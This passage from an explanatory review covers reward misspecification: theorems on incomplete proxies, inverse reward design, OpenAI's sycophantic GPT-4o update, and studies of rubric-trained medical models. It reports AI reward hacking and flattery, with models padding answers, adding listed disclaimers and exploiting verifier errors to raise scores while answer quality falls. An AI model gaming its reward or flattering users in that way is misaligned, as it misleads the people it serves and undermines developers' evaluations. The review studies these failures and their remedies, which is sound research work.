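| (10, 0) | The system has drained b to feed a | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| (5, 5) | Best possible state, for comparison | 2.24 | 4.47 |

On the way to (8, 2), the proxy and the true value rise by the same amount, so a developer who compared them only during this stage would see no difference between them. Once the spare resources run out, the system can raise *a* only by taking from *b*, which raises the proxy by another 0.33 but lowers the true value by 1.08.

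Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose true value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers' proxy counts only revenue and engagement. In their simulation, the true value rose at first and then fell, whichever two attributes the proxy counted. The sum of the squared attributes can't exceed 100, so the true value can reach 20 when all four attributes get an equal share, but at most 14.1 when the two that the proxy omits drop to zero.

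### When the loss is certain

Theorem 1 doesn't show that the result is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that it may not be suboptimal. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y and the budget is x + y ≤ 5. Each unit moved from x to y loses one point and gains two, so reducing x to zero is optimal. Even in the square-root example, the final value of 3.16 is higher than the starting value of 2.83.

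Theorem 2 gives a necessary and sufficient condition for every incomplete proxy to be capable of causing unlimited loss of true value. For every level u, the set of feasible states with a true value of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. Unlimited loss means that, for any u and any omitted attribute, optimising the proxy ends at a true value of u or lower, provided that the attribute's minimum is low enough.

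The loss depends heavily on how low b can go. Suppose the true value is −2⁻ᵃ − 2⁻ᵇ, so each unit lost from an attribute doubles the harm from that attribute. The budget is still 10 and the proxy is still a. The starting point, (2, 2), has a value of −0.5. If b can't go below 0, the system ends at (10, 0) with a value of about −1. If b can fall to −5, it ends at (15, −5) with a value of about −32.

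Neth objects that this condition is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the minimum is low enough, which it may not be. He also finds it too strong, because it rules out any value function with a limit on how bad things can get, although a proxy can fail in those cases too. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. The square-root example fails this condition from (2, 2) but meets it from (4, 4), where the system would lower the true value from 4.00 to 3.16. An incomplete proxy is therefore more dangerous when things are already going fairly well.

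### Partial concern and wrong weights

Theorem 1 also assumes that the proxy is all that drives the system. A language model may have learned some honesty or tact before anyone trains it on a score, and Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In their version, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, and it acts as if quality i had this weight:

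- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the quality
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't

Here wᵢ is the quality's true importance, rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that, when effort has diminishing returns, qualities outside the evaluation never get more effort than they should, and the overall value is lower than it could be.

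Suppose all the weights in the square-root example are 1 and λ is 0.5. The system acts as if a had a weight of 1 and b a weight of 0.5, and it settles at (8, 2). The true value there is 4.24, only slightly below the best possible 4.47. With λ at 0.9, the system settles at about (9.9, 0.1), where the true value is 3.46. So an omitted quality doesn't have to fall to its minimum, but it falls further as the score gains influence.

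A designer would get the same (9.9, 0.1) from a proxy that lists both attributes but gives b only a tenth of its proper weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies of this kind, which increase in every attribute people value but make the wrong trade-offs. If the feasible states are bounded, some such proxy drives the true value to a level η or below exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less. The frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. In the paper's example, a system that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Depending on the weights, it may serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely. Listing every attribute therefore does not guarantee a good outcome, although the theorem shows only that harmful weights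 exist and does not establish how likely training is to produce them.

All these models assume that the qualities compete. But if checking facts makes an answer both more accurate and more complete, rewarding either quality can improve the other.

### Remedies inside the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose freezing the omitted attributes. In the square-root example, b would stay at 2 and the system would stop at (8, 2). With a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value. This is difficult because the system must avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed for it.

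Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly. At (8, 2), a person could switch the proxy to √b, let the system move resources back to b and stop it at (5, 5). This remedy is guaranteed to work only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. A wasteful system could destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a, and the safest policy would be to turn it off immediately. The person must also choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time, meaning the largest gain in true value per unit of resources. At (8, 2), b has twice the sensitivity of a.

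Combining the two remedies gives the best result in theory. When the proxy always includes the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes and the system holds the rest fixed, the state converges to the best one possible.

Neth points out that designers use proxies because they can't measure everything, whereas this plan requires them to know the sensitivity of every attribute in every state. Neth more modestly suggests running the system until things seem to be getting worse overall, then stopping it and looking for a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, but it requires only a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse and a system that people can switch off.

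### Lava the designer never met

A designer can hardly monitor an attribute they haven't thought of. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She thinks only of dirt, grass and targets when she writes the reward, but after deployment the robot encounters lava. Alice chose no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight through it.

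Their solution treats the stated reward as evidence of what Alice wants. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β E[ w\*ᵀφ(ξ) ] )

The stated weights are w̃, the true weights are w\*, and M̃ is the training environment. φ(ξ) counts the features, such as cells of grass, along a route ξ that the robot would take under the stated reward. β measures how good a designer Alice is. Inverting this formula with Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible set of true weights.

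The training environment contains no lava, so every route there has a lava count of zero, and the true weight of lava doesn't affect the calculation. Alice would have been just as likely to write this reward if she hated lava, loved it or didn't care. The robot can learn a lot about dirt and grass from her choice, but it remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

To avoid the lava, the robot has to be cautious as well as uncertain. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a short route crosses one lava cell and is otherwise worth 8 points, while a detour is worth 6. The robot considers three equally likely values for lava: −10, 0 and +10. The short route is still worth 8 on average, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because the short route could be worth −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning.

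They tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld (a simulated map of square cells). The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for lava, although Alice had never needed it. In a harder version, it had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers per cell whose typical values depended on the terrain. In both versions, robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally.

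The method worked less well when a classifier first labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on those labels. The classifier had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for a target, much as a classifier without a "horse" class may label a horse "cat". The robot can be cautious about lava only if its inputs show that lava is different.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. In the invented example, it would take the detour even if the strange cell were worth +10. They suggest that the robot could ask the designer about unfamiliar things. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the robot's features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum would describe what Alice wants.

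### Why gaps are routine

The missing lava penalty might look like a careless mistake, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such gaps are normal. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 seems complete. However, it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. A complete contract would have to specify the payment for every action in every possible circumstance, and economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can rarely write one. Several of the reasons apply to rewards too:

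- *Nobody thought of it.* Alice's reward has no lava penalty for this reason.
- *Covering it would cost too much.* Designers may know about a rare case and decide that it isn't worth the work.
- *Nobody can check it.* A court can't enforce a term it can't verify, and a developer can't train on a quality that no available method can score.
- *The parties expect to revise the terms.* They may prefer to wait until they know more.

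Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their comparison with contracts supports the claim that gaps will be common, but it doesn't show how much harm a typical gap does. Many incomplete contracts work well because law and custom fill the gaps. A supplier knows not to send rotten peas even if the contract doesn't forbid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that can fill in such implied terms.

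Wang and Huang expect the gaps to grow as AI systems use more tools, because a task can also go wrong when one tool's output feeds into another. If every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality to check, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This growth is an assumption of the model, not a measurement, and many pairs of tools may never interact.

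### A pandemic policy that ignored politics

An early experiment showed that omitting something from a reward can be nearly harmless when the optimiser is weak but harmful when it is stronger. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained systems on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. In one environment, the system controlled social distancing rules during a simulated COVID outbreak based on data from Austin, Texas. The true reward combined health, economic and political costs, but the flawed reward left out the political cost.

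As network size increased, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell, dropping sharply at a certain size. The larger network tightened the rules much earlier than the smaller one. This kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger network did well on everything included in the proxy. But it imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which is politically damaging. When the proxy instead included all three factors but gave too little weight to health, the true reward didn't fall.

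The experiment shows that a successful test with a small network is weak evidence of how a larger one will behave under the same reward. It doesn't show how real voters would react, because the political cost was a term in the researchers' reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. In the COVID simulation, the AUC was 45%, 60% or 88%, depending on how they measured the difference, and they had only 13 policies to test.

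### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its widely used chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI knew about this tendency but didn't measure it. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

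OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explained that OpenAI combines several reward signals during training. These reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

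By this account, part of the training reward discouraged flattery but lost influence. This resembles the wrong weights that Cross and colleagues study more than the omission in Theorem 1. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says changes to memory and data freshness may have contributed. The account describes no experiment that separates these causes.

The clearer omission was in the checks before launch. The company ran the following:

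- *Offline evaluations* tested mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness on fixed datasets. The results generally looked good.
- *Safety evaluations* dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- *A/B tests* gave the new version to a small number of users and recorded their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. These users seemed to like it.
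- *Hands-on testing* let experienced staff judge how the model behaved in conversation.

None of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The A/B tests were particularly unlikely to expose it because they measured the same kind of approval that the new training signal rewarded. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model will score better on both the A/B tests and the training signal.

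Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about its changed tone and style, and the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had to decide whether to act on these impressions or on the good results elsewhere, and it launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI didn't measure sycophancy before launching the update, but it knew about the risk, whereas Alice had never thought of lava. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Developers who know about a quality can build a test for it or delay a launch until they have one. For qualities they don't know about, they need more general safeguards, such as a system that is cautious in unfamiliar situations or testers whose vague complaints can stop a release.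 Having a name for the problem wasn't enough at OpenAI, because testers noticed a symptom without connecting it to sycophancy.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some updates, to let volunteers try a version before release.

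By August, OpenAI had scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training its next main model, GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are large improvements, but if the tests used the same kind of scoring as the training, they could miss forms of flattery that the scoring doesn't detect.

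The system card described emotional dependency as particularly hard to measure, partly because it appeared to be rare. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance in April but hadn't yet included it in its launch checks. In October, the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a set of tests for it.

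## Medical answers trained on rubrics that leave qualities out

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update does not establish how much each change contributed to the flattery. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues reported experiments that separate the effects of verifier errors from the effects of rubric gaps.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers without access to the rubric, the verifier scored them, and training made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

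Each subject had one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the results but was not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

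### Errors by the verifier

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and asked how many of those credits were wrong:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

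In medicine, the rate rose from 39% to 65% under the weak verifier. Under the strong one it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Science showed the same contrast. Part of the rise could happen without the model learning to fool the verifier, because random mistakes make up a larger share of new credits once real improvements become rare. But that wouldn't explain why GPT-4o-mini's score for the medical answers kept climbing until the end of training, while the panel's score for the same answers peaked midway and then slipped. The most common mistake was to credit a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one.

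In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced verifier failures by adding a bonus for a known quirk, such as self-praise or certain words, to an ordinary verifier's score. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

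To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the final model from the medical run that used the strong verifier. The three panel models judged every pair both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric.

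| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The two headline percentages don't quite match the paper's table of counts, possibly because they treat ties differently. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. Among these, the trained model won 86.3% with the rubric and the original won 82.2% without it. If only unanimous verdicts count, 255 prompts remain and the figures are 91.4% and 84.7%. Individually, the judges preferred the original on 68% to 73% of prompts. All these figures support the same conclusion. The most direct evidence is that on 304 of the 432 prompts, the trained model won with the rubric and the original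 won without it.

The overall decline is reported as −1.02 when averaged over the three judges, but as −0.95 for the same model in a comparison across runs. The second figure probably comes from GPT-5.4 alone, since that judge's own figure is −0.94. In the same comparison, the medical run with the weak verifier lost 2.26 points, so the better verifier removed more than half of the decline in medicine. In science it removed about four fifths (−1.65 became −0.31). The remaining decline doesn't reflect only the qualities the rubrics left out, because even the strong verifier still credited some criteria that the whole panel rejected.

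### What the criteria reward

Mahmoud and colleagues think the remaining decline comes from what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts into presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, and absence criteria, which reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The last two columns show how much of each group the answers satisfied.

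| Criteria | Share of weight | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Topics mentioned | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
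| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Safety disclaimers increased the most, yet the judges' rating for safety fell slightly. The model had learned to add the warnings on the list without, in the judges' view, giving safer answers overall. The few correctness criteria fit the proposed explanation less well, because the trained model satisfied slightly more of them even though its rating for factual correctness fell.

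The model gained these points without being shown the rubrics' criteria. When the researchers put the criteria in the original model's prompt, the panel scored its answers at 0.75, compared with 0.25 without them. A model can meet more criteria it hasn't been shown by including more information, and this is probably a large part of what the model learned in training. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

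Longer answers made more factual claims, including more false ones. Among answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). False claims therefore seem to increase because the answers make more claims overall, but a patient could still act on one of the extra false claims.

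### Two answers about heartburn

An invented rubric shows how this can happen with a perfect verifier. Someone asks what to do about two weeks of heartburn. One answer has four sentences, all true and useful. The other has 24, some of them repetitive, and falsely claims that milk at bedtime cures heartburn and that antacids never interact with other medicines.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
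|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to see a doctor | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Names three foods or drinks that can cause heartburn | 4 | No | Yes |
| Mentions antacids | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests raising the head of the bed | 3 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Makes no false medical statement | 2 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | 20 | **0.65** | **0.90** |

As in the real rubrics, presence criteria hold about 90% of the weight. The criterion on false statements is all or nothing, so the long answer loses 0.10 for its first false statement and nothing for the second, and correcting only one of them would not raise its score. Its repetition doesn't lower the score either. If the criterion on false statements had a weight of 8 instead of 2, the short answer would win by 0.73 to 0.69.

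This list gives correctness too little weight and omits conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues' result also mixes underweighted qualities with omitted ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted-attribute theorem covers only the omitted qualities.

### How much depends on the judges

The judges without a rubric were still instructed to rate completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall score. Two of these qualities, conciseness and relevance, count directly against padding.

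The scale for factual correctness also used the number of errors rather than the share of claims that were wrong. One or two errors meant a rating of 5, and three or four meant a 3. If 5% of a model's claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has one error on average and gets about 5, while an answer with 60 claims has three and gets about 3, although the model is equally reliable per claim. The instructions also required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it partly builds in a preference for the original model's shorter answers. A doctor looking for possibilities to rule out might prefer the longer ones.

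No person compared the two models' answers. The study used experts' marks to check how well the panel applies individual criteria, but those marks covered other answers and didn't include overall preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so another random seed might have given a larger or smaller decline. They acknowledge this and describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational.

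The same trained model did much less badly on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, where its overall rating fell by only 0.24 and its safety rating rose by 0.03. By majority vote, the judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts where both comparisons had a winner. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects fit HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, where absence criteria make up 22.5% of the weight. That balance can't explain the ratings, because the model wasn't trained on these rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them. A likelier reason is that the model's answers lengthened less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

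### Adding the missing qualities

A stronger test of the mechanism is to reward the missing qualities and train again. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same starting model, medical prompts and judge instructions but a different verifier. After standard rubric training, the model won only 10.6% of comparisons with the original.

They then added a measure of precision. A language model divides the answer into units of roughly one sentence and decides whether each is necessary (N = 1) and factually correct (C = 1). With n units,

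precision = (1/n) Σ NᵢCᵢ

The new reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and the share of the rubric that the answer covers, so a high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other. In the heartburn example, the short answer covers 61% of the weight of the presence criteria. If all its sentences are necessary and correct, its reward is 0.76 with equal weights. The long answer meets all the presence criteria, but if only 10 of its 24 sentences are necessary and correct, its reward is 0.59.

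With this reward, the model's win rate against the original rose to 68.0%, and on HealthBench it rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. Coverage of the rubric stayed about the same. The improvement supports the idea that the reward's omissions had caused much of the harm, since the kind of training was otherwise the same. The test was favourable, though, because the judge's instructions emphasise qualities close to those the researchers had just added. They report that the trained model stayed ahead of the original under other instructions too.

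A sentence still counts as necessary only if it contributes to a criterion listed in the rubric. If the answer warns about a drug interaction that the rubric's writer didn't think of, the warning lowers the reward even when it is true and important, whereas it would not have affected the standard reward.

### A dispute about the cause

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal with two other models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using three training seeds for each. It measured appropriateness with physician-written criteria that the researchers had kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. For Qwen3-4B, the HealthBench score that such papers usually report rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", one trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians'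 criteria, one of which was that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the reader.

Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers and scored them again. On a 100-point scale, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the standard reward by 7.3 points, and adding relevant but unrequested material raised it by 22.7. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Because these were controlled changes, they show directly that the reward favours additions, which the correlations in Mahmoud and colleagues' study could only suggest.

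The paper nevertheless attributes most of the problem to adding up the criteria, because an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up for it with several easy points. The researchers changed one part of the training at a time.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Standard weighted sum | 26.0 | 11,700 |
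| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with one criterion added | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all or nothing | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Rewritten groups and the added criterion | 43.1 | 9,200 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, so the way they are combined clearly matters. Keeping the ordinary sum but adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2. The researchers leave this criterion out of their proposed method because it closely matches what the physicians' criteria check, but that match also makes it a direct test of the effect of omission. On these figures, the omission and the sum look about equally important, and fixing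 both still left the model 11 points below where it started.

The overall mark is harder to interpret because a judge that reads the whole list and gives one mark can consider qualities that no criterion mentions. Switching to an overall mark may therefore correct for omitted qualities as well as for problems with adding up the scores. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so that test doesn't rule out length as a cause, though it does show that cutting length by 42% isn't enough.

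The measured loss in appropriateness depends on the judge. It was 28 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, scored the answers, and 8 points when a judge from the same family as the training verifier scored them.

### Where rubric training helped

The same paper also trained models on science, dialogue and writing, and asked two judges, without giving them a rubric, which answers they preferred. The table shows how often each judge chose the untrained model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

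| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, and its scores on general criteria such as relevance and lack of repetition also rose. The researchers don't know why writing differs.

The two judges gave nearly opposite verdicts on science. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated repetition separately, it failed almost every answer it had preferred from the trained model, so it had detected the padding but given more weight to completeness. A win rate without a rubric therefore reflects one judge's priorities, and a model can learn to exploit those too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes a model that was trained against one judge and produced answers that also fooled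 the stronger judge meant to catch such tricks.

In general chat, *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that rubric training raised the win rates of three models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares whole answers. One model improved by 56% even on the version that corrects for length. Rubric training also doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) found no detectable trend in length over 50 steps of training on expert-curated criteria for following instructions, though the run was short and the model changed very little during it.

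In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported the benefits that first drew attention to the method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Their best method achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over training on a judge's single rating without a rubric. That method also used one overall mark, so unlisted qualities could still affect the reward.

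The HealthBench gain warrants some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the results. Mahmoud and colleagues later chose the same model as their weak verifier. GPQA-Diamond is better evidence because each question has a correct option and longer answers get no extra credit. But it isn't quite evidence of improvement in an unlisted quality, because stating the right conclusion is one of the two highest-weighted criteria in the paper's example science rubric.

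Gunjal and colleagues also removed the "pitfall" criteria, which are supposed to discourage errors, and the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a language model writing such criteria has trouble anticipating which mistakes matter. The only pitfall in their printed medical example, about a dose of sodium bicarbonate, penalises an answer for not mentioning the risk of overcorrection, so despite its label it rewards adding a sentence.

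Different starting models may explain some of the disagreement. Gunjal and colleagues began with a version of Qwen without chat training, while Mahmoud and colleagues began with the chat version, whose answers were already fairly concise and relevant. This explanation fits Neth's argument that an incomplete proxy is more dangerous when things are already going well, but nobody has tested it by training both versions with the same rubrics and judges.

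## Rubrics revised during training

In the medical experiments, the rubrics omitted or underweighted qualities such as brevity, and training optimized strongly for the qualities they did reward. Some repairs proposed since then add new criteria, which can name a missing quality. Others limit how strongly training optimizes for the existing criteria, or change how the verdicts combine into a score. The last two kinds can improve answers considerably but still leave the missing quality unnamed.

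### Criteria from differences between answers

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, introduced OnlineRubrics, which extends the rubric while the model trains. At each training step, it does the following for each prompt:

1. The model in training writes several answers, and a control model writes several more. The control is either the model as it was before training or the model from the previous step.
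2. The method pairs up the answers, eight pairs by default. A second language model, the extractor, reads each pair alongside the existing rubric and lists differences that the rubric ignores.
3. The extractor turns the useful differences into criteria with positive weights. Its instructions tell it to watch for answers that exploit loopholes in the rubric, and to base every criterion on something in one of the two answers.
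4. A further request to a language model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
5. A grader scores the answers on the original and new criteria together, and training updates the model.

Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the need to revise rubrics during training with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, and both get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the researchers consider useful. The other adds that the calcium carbonate formed is slightly soluble in acidic conditions, which is true but irrelevant. If the extractor turned the first addition into a criterion worth 3 points (a weight invented for this example), the first answer would score 12/12 and the second 9/12.

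The example also shows that a new criterion can reward a false statement. Sulphur dioxide turns limewater milky too, so the reaction isn't specific to carbon dioxide. The extractor compares two answers but has no outside source to check them against.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave the model that writes the criteria more information. They trained a research agent, a language model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. The criteria writer receives documents from a web search before training starts, and later the results of the agent's own searches. It writes positive criteria for useful content that the rubric lacks and negative criteria for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.

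To keep the list short, the system deletes any added criterion on which all the sampled answers score the same, and keeps the criteria whose scores vary most. This reduces the amount of grading, but it can delete an important criterion that every answer currently fails.

The 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 53.9 before this training and 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research. The changing criteria may not account for all of the gain, because the training also rewarded correct formatting, searching and good citations.

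### A bound on the error from missing criteria

Rezaei and colleagues support their method with a bound on how far missing criteria can mislead training. They assume that the true value of an answer o to a prompt x is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter. Some of these are in the rubric (E, for explicit) and the rest are not (I, for implicit):

U(x, o) = w_E · f_E(x, o) + w_I · f_I(x, o)

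The entries of f are 1 for each criterion the answer meets and 0 for the others, and w holds the weights. The rubric's reward, R, has only the first term. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ along a gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. If g_U is the gradient for the true value and g_R the gradient for the rubric's reward, Proposition 1 states that

‖g_U − g_R‖₂ ≤ √( E[ ‖∇_θ log π_θ(o|x)‖² ] ) × ‖w_I‖₁

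The square root depends only on the model and measures how sensitive the probabilities of its answers are to small changes in its parameters. The last factor is the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring signs. If two criteria with weights of 3 and 2 are missing, this factor is 5. Adding the criterion with weight 3 to the rubric lowers the factor to 2, which cuts the bound by 60%.

The two gradients differ only because of the missing term w_I · f_I, whose absolute value is at most ‖w_I‖₁ because every entry of f_I is 0 or 1. The proof then uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate this term from the part that depends on the model.

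Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, because the bound only limits how large the error can be. The bound also depends on the grader's verdicts being correct and on each new criterion being on the true list with its true weight. A criterion that rewards a false claim about limewater, for example, introduces an error that the bound doesn't cover.

An intermediate step of the proof is more informative than the final result because it shows that the error depends on how much the missing term varies. If all the model's answers to a prompt lack some quality, that quality adds nothing to the gradient error. But the model also can't learn it from those answers, since this kind of training works by favouring some answers over others.

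OnlineRubrics has a similar limit. It can find only those differences between the sampled answers that the extractor detects. If both answers in every pair leave out a dangerous drug interaction, comparing them won't reveal the omission. The choice of control could affect which differences appear. Once a model has started to pad its answers, the version from before training can still supply short ones for contrast, but the version from the previous step has probably started padding too.

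### What the added criteria changed

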